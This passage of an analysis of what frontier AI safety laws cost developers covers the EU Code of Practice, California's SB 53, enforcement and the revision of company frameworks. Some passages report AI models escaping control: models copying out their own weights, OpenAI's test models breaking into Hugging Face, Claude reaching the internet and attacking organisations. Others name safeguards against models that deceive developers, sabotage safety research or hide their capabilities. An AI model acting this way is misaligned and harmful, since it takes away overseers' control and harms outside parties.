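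The cost of these estimates could vary widely. A signatory may express a risk as a probability distribution or just as "moderate", so one company might spend months on modelling and another a few days on a memo. Each company also still chooses how much risk it will accept. AI Frontiers contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator sets the limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

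### Outside evaluators

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test each new model. The leading developers already used outside testers, but often gave them limited access. Under the Code, evaluators must get adequate access, information, time, computing power and engineering support. Where appropriate, this access includes the model's internal workings and a version with few or no safeguards.

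The Code recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whether company staff or outsiders do them. Following this recommendation could delay a release, and the delay could cost more than the evaluators' fees. If a developer's own final checks take 12 business days, and outsiders start at the same time but take the full 20, the release slips by eight business days. The developer might avoid the delay by letting outsiders start on an earlier version, but their results might not hold for the final model.

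A company that cannot find qualified outside evaluators may go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few organisations can do this work, so a cost estimate that assumes full outside testing of every model may be too high.

The Code requires outside testing to continue after release. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days. This ongoing duty goes well beyond inviting a few firms to test a model before launch. It also creates a security risk, because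 the version with the fewest safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked.

### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

The Code exempts less capable models from much of this work. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it compares well with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well, which is assumed if the company developed it.

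The newer model must then pass three checks. The company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. And the company must know of no other difference that would make it materially more dangerous.

A model that qualifies needs no independent evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its model report. The company still has to write the report and explain why the model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

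The exemption can greatly change a cost estimate. Suppose a developer releases two flagship models and four smaller ones each year, and already pays for outside evaluations of the flagships. Each evaluation costs $2 million. An analyst who overlooks the exemption would add $8 million a year for evaluating the smaller models, but the added cost is zero if all four qualify.

Models that were on the market before July 2025 can serve as reference models without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to believe their risks are unacceptable. This is convenient for developers, but it makes the exemption that relies on these models only as sound as the older, voluntary testing. The exemption is of little use for a model more capable than any before it, so most of the Code's cost falls on flagship models.

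### Protecting the weights

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its security, while the Code requires it to name the attackers it will defend against. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, which Samwald and colleagues define as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing tools for cyberattacks, but no access to the company. They must also include insiders, such as disgruntled employees, spies who have taken a job at the company, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out. A developer must plan for attacks by a foreign intelligence service only if it expects them.

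The Code then lists measures. Some are routine in any serious technology company, such as multi-factor authentication and regular software updates, and for these the gap is surely one of form. Others may mean new work even for the leaders:

- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- background checks on everyone who might get access to unreleased weights
- periodic tests of employees' integrity
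- hardware that protects the weights while the model is running, where appropriate

A company can replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective, and it can phase them in as its models become more capable. This commitment does not require a company to protect a model that is weaker than one whose weights anyone can download.

### Incidents

The deadline for a first report to the AI Office depends on the harm. It runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and applies even if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm.

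| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the root cause and include what the model produced.

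These gaps are mostly procedural, because a competent company would investigate a serious incident anyway. However, a company needs staff on call and good records to meet the two-day and five-day deadlines, since it cannot explain what a model did if it has deleted the logs. The Code also covers more events than SB 53, such as a theft of model weights that hurts nobody.

### The model report and the people behind it

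Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on it, redacted only where national security laws require. The report covers how the company built the model, the evaluation results, the safeguards, and the company's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version with that argument straight away.

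The leading developers already put much of this in their system cards, so for them the code would mostly change how the information is presented. Some of the contents would be new, though. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. Companies normally keep such plans secret. For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report, based on a fresh assessment, at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. A developer like xAI, whose published assessments had large gaps, would also have to add the missing tests.

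The public may see little of what developers report to the AI Office. The Code requires developers to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, a limit that disappointed CSET. AI Frontiers describes publication simply as a requirement. Because of the limit, developers do not automatically have to write a public version of each report.

The Code also requires company boards to make sure that the staff responsible for risk have enough people, money, information and computing power, but it sets no amounts. The leading developers already have testing teams, so they may only need to document what they provide, unless the AI Office decides that this is not enough. A company without such a team would have to hire one. Computing power could be expensive even for a leading developer, because evaluators may want the same chips as the staff who train the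 next model.

Developers can satisfy the governance rules by assigning risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or products, though some may have to reorganise to do so. Protection for whistleblowers became weaker during the drafting. Prović notes that the final text relies on the existing EU directive, which probably doesn't protect employees in the United States.

### Who signed and who refused

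The Commission's page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller, and the safety chapter matters only to companies with the most capable models. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign at all. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that month that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the scope of the Act. Opposition was wider than the list of refusals suggests, since the chief executives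 of 46 companies had asked for a two-year pause in the Act's duties for general-purpose models, according to AI Frontiers.

If Meta is right about the scope, it may be able to comply for less than the signatories do, but the Commission will judge whether its methods are adequate. The other developers may have signed because they expected an alternative route to cost more or attract closer scrutiny, so their decisions do not show that the Code is cheap. xAI's choice is more informative because it signed the safety chapter even though its testing was among the weakest. It may have expected the work to be affordable or the enforcement to be lenient.

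### Enforcement since August 2026

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most capable models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then.

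Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked companies how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Code is most likely to require new work in these areas. A company that ignores such a request can get a second one and then a fine.

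Companies' answers to questions are still self-reported. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them. Without such checks, a company with inadequate safety practices can improve its paperwork instead, by describing its tests and safeguards more favourably than they deserve.

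The first real challenge for enforcement came from accidents during model testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai). The Commission questioned both companies in October. According to Uuk, it has asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, what the companies have since changed, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

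In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and they happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. AI Frontiers had already called the omission of models that stay inside a company a crucial gap. Bloomberg's sources, however, thought the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and wins, developers will have to contain models securely in their own laboratories long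 before release. The summer's incidents suggest this would require new work even from OpenAI and Anthropic.

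## What changes when a promise becomes a legal duty

A law that makes a developer's safety work mandatory adds the last term of the cost formula, the cost of legal status, even if the work itself stays the same. The developer has to keep proof of what it did, have lawyers check what it publishes, allow for possible fines, and give up some freedom to change its plans quickly.

### Why the same work costs more

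Suppose a company's framework promises a biological-weapons test on every new model, and the testing team has always run one. While the promise is voluntary, the team can run the test and discuss the score in a meeting without keeping a formal record. Once the promise is binding, the company may have to show a court two years later which version of the model the team tested, what it scored and who decided that the score was acceptable. The test costs the same as before, but somebody has to write down and store these details.

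SB 53 has no routine inspections, so a company cannot predict which records it will need. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. A complaint could concern any model, so a careful company keeps records for all of them. The Illinois audit will require much of this record-keeping from 2028 anyway.

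The act also forbids misleading statements about compliance. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators narrowed the ban by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith. The exemption lowers the risk of a fine but probably doesn't reduce legal review, because a review before publication is good evidence that a statement was reasonable.

A researcher might write in a system card that the team "tested the model extensively" for cyber risk. A lawyer will ask what "extensively" means and whether the team tested the final version. If each card takes 100 hours of lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour and 100 hours of researchers' time at $300, review costs $130,000 a card, or $520,000 a year for four cards. These figures are invented, but they suggest review costs much less than the testing.

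A legal duty may also make the card less useful, though this effect is less visible. The legally safest wording often says little, and a company that drafts defensively will use it in place of candid descriptions. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which mostly praises SB 53, raises a similar worry about the quarterly summaries of internal risk. Companies must file them even when nothing has changed, and they could become a formality that gives officials little information.

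The fines themselves are small for companies of this size. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that fines scale with severity, up to $1 million per violation. For a company right at the $500 million revenue threshold, one maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares the fine with Anthropic's revenue, which was then approaching $20 billion a year. At $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue, while the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million.

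Total fines would depend partly on how a court counted violations. A developer that skipped a promised test on four models might have committed one violation or four. Even so, with a 10% chance of one maximum fine each year, a company would pay only $100,000 a year on average. Its managers may well care more about a public finding that it broke a safety law, which could drive away customers.

The loss of freedom is harder to estimate in dollars. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework at any time, so the developer loses only the freedom to depart from the framework without openly revising it.

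A Google release shows how turning a promise into a legal duty could matter. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' promises, notes that Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

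A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that the company had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. If so, following the framework strictly might have meant publishing the evaluations a week earlier or releasing the update a week later.

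A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $385 million a week. If 1% of that depended on the release, a week's delay would cost $3.8 million, nearly four times the maximum fine for one violation.

Because a developer may amend its framework, there is a ceiling on what any one promise can cost it under SB 53:

cost of a binding promise = min(cost of keeping it, cost of openly changing it)

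Suppose a promised safeguard would cost $10 million to build. Amending the framework to remove the promise would cost $200,000 in drafting and legal work, and the company expects the bad publicity to cost another $3 million. The company will amend the framework, at a cost of $3.2 million, and the public will not get the safeguard. The cost of amending therefore limits both the law's cost and its benefit. This limit does not apply in the same way to the EU Code, because signatories cannot amend the Code's minimum requirements.

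### Vague terms and uneven enforcement

Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who write about AI law and policy, think such laws carry a larger hidden cost. They objected mainly to SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025), a reply first published in Lawfare, summarises their arguments before answering them.

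The first version of the RAISE Act would have required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster. Frazier objected that such words are ambiguous. A company can learn what they mean only when a court rules, so until then its lawyers will advise it to do more than the law probably requires. These extra precautions cost money, even though no clause mentions them, and a company that takes the law seriously will spend more on them than one that does not.

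Frazier also expected the state attorney general to have too few resources and to use them badly, so companies would find it hard to predict which breaches would lead to a lawsuit. He thought penalties of $10 million to $30 million could be too small for the largest companies and too large for smaller ones. He doubted there were enough independent auditors to do the checks the bill required.

Ball and Rozenshtein raised mostly similar objections to SB 1047. They added that a state's law affects a national industry, but the state's view of how much risk to accept for the sake of innovation may not represent the country's.

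Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, criticised attaching duties to individual models because developers change them almost weekly, which makes it hard to say when a new one begins. A threshold that catches only the most advanced models today will also catch more ordinary ones later, including those of smaller firms that may not be able to comply. SB 53 avoids the problem for small firms by applying most of its duties only to developers above a revenue threshold, but the problem of weekly changes still affects its rule on "substantially modified" models.

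Salib argues that the critics have described problems that every law has. All laws contain some vague terms, all regulators have limited resources, and any fine hurts a small company more than a large one. Flexible wording can help where nobody yet knows the best precautions. He adds that both bills covered only companies spending over $100 million on training, left the choice of safety measures to those companies, capped the penalties and barred private lawsuits. If such bills failed, he expected a worse law or none.

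This is a good argument for passing a law, but the uncertainty still has a cost. Frazier, Ball and Rozenshtein are right that an estimate should include that cost, even though every law brings it.

Legal uncertainty is probably lower under SB 53 than under the bills they criticised. SB 53 has no general duty to adopt "appropriate" safeguards, and New York modelled its amended act on California's. Some vague terms remain, such as a "material" change to a framework. But much of the uncertainty now lies in frameworks that developers write themselves and can clarify. According to Gallagher, Ball has since said that SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to set the best standards. Singer and colleagues note that Ball now works at OpenAI.

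### Legal risks that existed already

Some of this exposure predates the frontier AI laws. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already have force in American negligence law, under which people can sue over harm caused by someone's carelessness. Courts deciding whether a company was careless often look at customs and standards in its industry. Guidelines such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST can therefore help define reasonable care even though no statute requires anyone to follow them.

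Following the rest of the industry is not always a defence. In 1932 a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care by not fitting a working radio receiver, although most tugs did without one. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a cheap and effective test could be liable even if its rivals skipped it too.

Laws against deceptive business practices cover broken promises more directly. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack by its experimental models on Hugging Face (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control,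 when in fact it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

The first page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. Pho had reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the attack (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

The same month, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders to change the companies' conduct. The Florida Attorney General's earlier suit against OpenAI, filed in June under that state's deceptive practices act, focuses instead on the harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users.

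These older laws can also supply a penalty when a new law has none. A California statute requires AI developers to summarise their training data but contains no enforcement clause. The Institute for Law & AI expects the attorney general to enforce it through the unfair competition law. xAI has challenged the statute in court as an unconstitutional taking of its trade secrets, so its legal costs began before the state had enforced anything.

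| Law | What the plaintiff has to show | Who can sue | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct that caused harm | People who suffered the harm | Damages, which can be very large |
| California's unfair competition law | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | The attorney general and some private plaintiffs | Court orders and, in the attorney general's cases, civil penalties |
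| SB 53 | A breach of the act, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under SB 53, the attorney general can now act when a developer breaches its framework, even if the breach hurt and misled nobody. Large developers also can no longer avoid the risk of legal action by promising nothing, because they have to publish a framework.

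Otherwise the older risks are probably larger. A developer with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing a $10 billion negligence case has an expected loss of $10 million a year, a hundred times the $100,000 expected from SB 53 fines in the earlier example. Both probabilities are invented, but any company with a serious chance of causing a disaster already has strong reasons to keep good records and check its public statements.

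An analyst should therefore attribute only part of the cost of these precautions to SB 53. That part is likely to be modest for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published detailed promises for years. It will be larger for a company that had said little in public.

### How developers rewrote their promises

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to serve as its framework under the act and other regulations. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by capability and explains how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic says the policy will describe best practice even where this goes beyond the law.

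Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them. She thinks Anthropic responded to the law by trying to minimise its commitments, and that an auditor would probably find the company in compliance with the framework because it was designed to be easy to meet.

A more favourable explanation is that a company may set itself more ambitious goals if it will not be fined each time it falls short. Forcing everything into one binding document could have made the whole document less ambitious. However, the Responsible Scaling Policy itself became less ambitious in one respect in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise to pause development.

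On either explanation, the split limits the burden of the legal duty. Anthropic has to maintain two documents but run each test only once, and its most detailed promises are outside the document that SB 53 obliges it to follow. Those promises still carry some legal risk, because the state could try to sue Anthropic for falsely telling the public that it was following the Responsible Scaling Policy.

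OpenAI also split its documents, in May 2026, but its binding one covers more than its voluntary one. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both SB 53 and the EU Code, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The binding framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, chemical and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three tiers for each category, with different safeguards for each tier. The Midas Project says the *Preparedness Framework* does not assess loss of control.

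Much of the extra breadth probably comes from Europe. The four categories match the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess, and the section headings follow the Code's steps of identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding whether to accept it. Attributing the whole cost of OpenAI's document to SB 53 would count some European compliance costs as costs of the California law.

One leading developer narrowed its binding promises and another broadened them, which is too little evidence of a general trend. Finding out whether Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI narrowed theirs after January 2026 would take a line-by-line comparison like the one Zhu made of earlier revisions.

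Developers do have a reason to make their frameworks vaguer, as xAI's experience before SB 53 took effect shows. Its August 2025 framework had an unusually clear rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Under SB 53, the attorney general could treat such a release as a violation. The easiest ways for a company to avoid that are to write in an exception for coding models or to remove the number.

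### The allegations against OpenAI

The first public test of a binding framework came within six weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, described it as the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". The company added that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

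The Midas Project alleged that one set of those safeguards was missing. The framework requires special protections for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Gallagher points out that the card's introduction mentions activating safeguards, but page 29 acknowledges that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. A careful legal review would probably have caught the mismatch.

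OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra protections applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had concluded from indirect tests and internal experts' judgment that the model lacked this ability, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

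Several outsiders who read the framework sided with the watchdog. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The cost depends far more on how the clause is interpreted than on the fine. If the safeguards were mandatory, OpenAI had to pay for them, delay the release or openly amend the rule. If OpenAI's reading is right, the clause cost it nothing in this case. The low estimate of what SB 53 added for this model should therefore be zero, and the high estimate should be the cost of the cheapest of those three options.

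After the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models used inside the company.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Its new complaint was that OpenAI had not used the tiers in its published Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. If each release counted as one violation, OpenAI could have to pay up to $3 million for the three.

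OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the act and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. The second allegation is simpler than the first because it concerns whether OpenAI published ratings it had said it would assign. Assigning and publishing the ratings would presumably have cost little for the risks OpenAI had already tested, but might have cost much more for loss of control if the company had no suitable assessment ready.

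Neither allegation is known to have led to a penalty under SB 53. The attorney general's lawsuit in November also accuses OpenAI of not following its own policies, but it concerns the security of the company's testing. So far, the consequences of breaking a framework have been mainly legal work and bad publicity.

### What developers get in return

A binding law also protects developers that do safety work from rivals that skip it. Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because it would hold all covered models to the same standard.

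Suppose two developers compete, and only one spends $20 million a year on safety tests. A law that makes the other spend the same removes the first developer's cost disadvantage at no extra cost to it. But the industry now spends $20 million more a year, so an estimate of the cost to all developers should not subtract the first developer's gain. SB 53 equalises costs less than this example suggests, because a rival can comply by promising less.

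In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to make it stronger. The request came a month after OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, so it may be better evidence of public pressure than of what compliance costs.

Legal certainty can save the industry money. Kierans and colleagues describe research in the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that well-documented safety management can significantly reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. They also argue that strict documentation rules in aviation made it easier for companies to innovate because they understood their legal position. If AI companies benefit in the same way, the savings will offset part of the cost of keeping records for SB 53.

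The size of that benefit depends on what the law offers in exchange. Ball's paper proposes a more explicit bargain, in which private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Certification would be voluntary, so a developer would seek it only if it expected the protection to be worth more than the cost. SB 53 gives no such protection, so a developer that follows its own framework perfectly can still face a negligence suit, although its records may help it win.

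## What developers would do if there were no law

In the 2021 dispute over the cost of the EU AI Act, the European Commission objected that Mueller's estimate ignored business-as-usual costs, because companies have to make their systems accurate and robust anyway if they want to sell them. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if the Commission believed this, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". A Commission spokesperson answered that the interests behind the Act, notably safety and fundamental rights, "cannot be left to the good will of companies".

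Mueller identified a dilemma for any law that people defend as cheap because it codifies existing practice. If developers would continue the practice without the law, the law costs little and protects almost nobody. If they would otherwise cut back, it does more good and costs more. Supporters can defend the law on either assumption, but they can't combine the low cost of the first with the protection of the second.

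Opponents of a law also have to use the same baseline for its costs and its benefits. Mueller's €31 billion estimate of the EU AI Act's cost assumed that companies would meet none of its requirements without the law. If that were true, the Act would have changed a great deal, and a fair comparison would have weighed the benefits of those changes against the €31 billion.

The Commission's answer suggests that the business-as-usual share can be high for one requirement and low for another in the same law. Companies make their systems accurate because customers pay for accuracy, but customers rarely pay extra to protect strangers. A supporter of the law can therefore consistently argue that the accuracy rules cost little and the safety rules provide most of the benefit, as long as they include the cost of the safety rules in the total.

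Customers want a reliable model, so developers would test for reliability with or without a law. They have less commercial reason to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, because that test mostly protects people who will never buy the product. Security for model weights falls in between, because a developer has good reason to guard an expensive asset but no commercial reason to consider the harm a thief might do to other people.

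### One law, four forecasts

In an invented example, a law requires a developer to have outsiders test all six of the models it releases each year. Each test costs $2 million, and making the tests a legal requirement adds $1 million a year. Each test prevents an average of $5 million in harm, though this is by far the least certain of these numbers. The table covers three years.

| Models the developer would test without the law | Tests the law adds | Added cost | Benefit | Net benefit |
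|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six every year | 0 | $3m | $0 | –$3m |
| Five, then six, then six | 1 | $5m | $5m | $0 |
| Five every year | 3 | $9m | $15m | $6m |
| Five, then three, then one | 9 | $21m | $45m | $24m |

The top row is Mueller's case. A law that requires only what the developer would have done anyway produces a small net loss, because the legal costs remain. Safety advocates have the bottom row in mind. A supporter who subtracts the $3 million cost from the $45 million benefit to claim a net gain of $42 million is combining figures from different rows. An opponent who quotes a cost of $21 million and no benefit makes the same mistake.

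A falling baseline can weaken the case for the law. If each test prevented only $1 million of harm, the four net results would be losses of $3 million, $4 million, $6 million and $12 million. The more the developer would have cut back, the more money the law would waste. The baseline determines how much the law changes the developer's behaviour, but an analyst has to show separately that the change is worth its cost.

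It is consistent to say that a law will probably cost very little and might do a lot of good, as long as the cost and benefit estimates use the same forecasts and probabilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the developer would have tested everything without the law and a 20% chance that it would have cut back as in the bottom row. The law's expected cost is then $6.6 million and its expected benefit is $9 million, so it is worth having even though it will most likely achieve nothing. The law would break even if the chance of a cutback were one in nine.

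Much therefore depends on how likely developers are to cut back, and the evidence from the past two years is mixed.

### Promises that developers weakened

In the best-known retreat, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy an implied promise to pause development if it could not keep a model's risks acceptable. The change came in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. As an example of the last problem, it cited a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that defending model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

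Competition was also part of Anthropic's reasoning for weakening its own safety policy. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Less than six months earlier, when it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic had warned that competition could push developers to weaken their safety programmes.

The retreat changed Anthropic's written commitments more than its practice. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. It also points out that the old promise to pause had an escape clause. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it whenever a rival passed one of Anthropic's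 thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. The pause was therefore not firm practice in 2025, even before the policy changed.

The outlook for voluntary safeguards in later years did get worse. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. Its commitment to protect future models' weights against foreign states is now only a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic says it managed its existing safeguards "at reasonable costs" but doubts it can do the same for stronger ones. This suggests that voluntary practices are fairly dependable only while they remain affordable.

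Such policies also change quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. A three-year forecast that assumes the current text won't change is probably wrong.

OpenAI added an escape clause of its own to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to prove it. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause anyway.

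These conditions are stricter than the criticism might suggest, but the clause still makes OpenAI's practice depend partly on its least careful rival, so an analyst can't forecast each developer separately. If OpenAI's safeguards rated ten on some scale and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards rated three, OpenAI could drop to four, provided the other conditions were met. A law that held the rival at seven would keep OpenAI above seven, even if the law required nothing new of OpenAI. Part of both the benefit and the cost of binding a careless company would therefore come from the effect on a careful one.

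OpenAI retreated more clearly on persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs, which it had tracked as one of its main risks. The same update, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), moved persuasion out of the framework, to be handled through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune described this as a change from mandatory testing to a voluntary consideration. Three months after the update, the EU's Code of Practice made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must always assess, and by May 2026 OpenAI's binding framework covered that risk too.

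This case is the closest to an experiment. OpenAI dropped its manipulation tests, a legal framework called for similar ones, and OpenAI took them up again, at least on paper. An analyst who used OpenAI's practice in early 2025 as the baseline would have estimated that the manipulation duty added little more than the cost of adapting existing tests. With its practice in May 2025 as the baseline, the estimate would have included most of the cost of a testing programme. The two estimates differ only because of a decision that OpenAI made without any law requiring it.

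Companies can also cut back on safety practices without changing their written policies. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Some of the time saved may have come from efficiency, since OpenAI had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases. If so, each review the law requires would cost less than old prices suggest. If the reviews instead became less thorough, companies are doing less voluntarily, and a law that requires thorough reviews would add more cost.

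Published model reports suggest weak practice at some companies more than a general decline. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, when no American law required one. The Midas Project suspects that Google published its card for the Deep Think update a week late. If so, SB 53 had not ended late reporting six weeks after it took effect.

### Promises that developers strengthened

Over the same period, developers took on new work. Five now let a federal centre test their models before release, though no law requires it.

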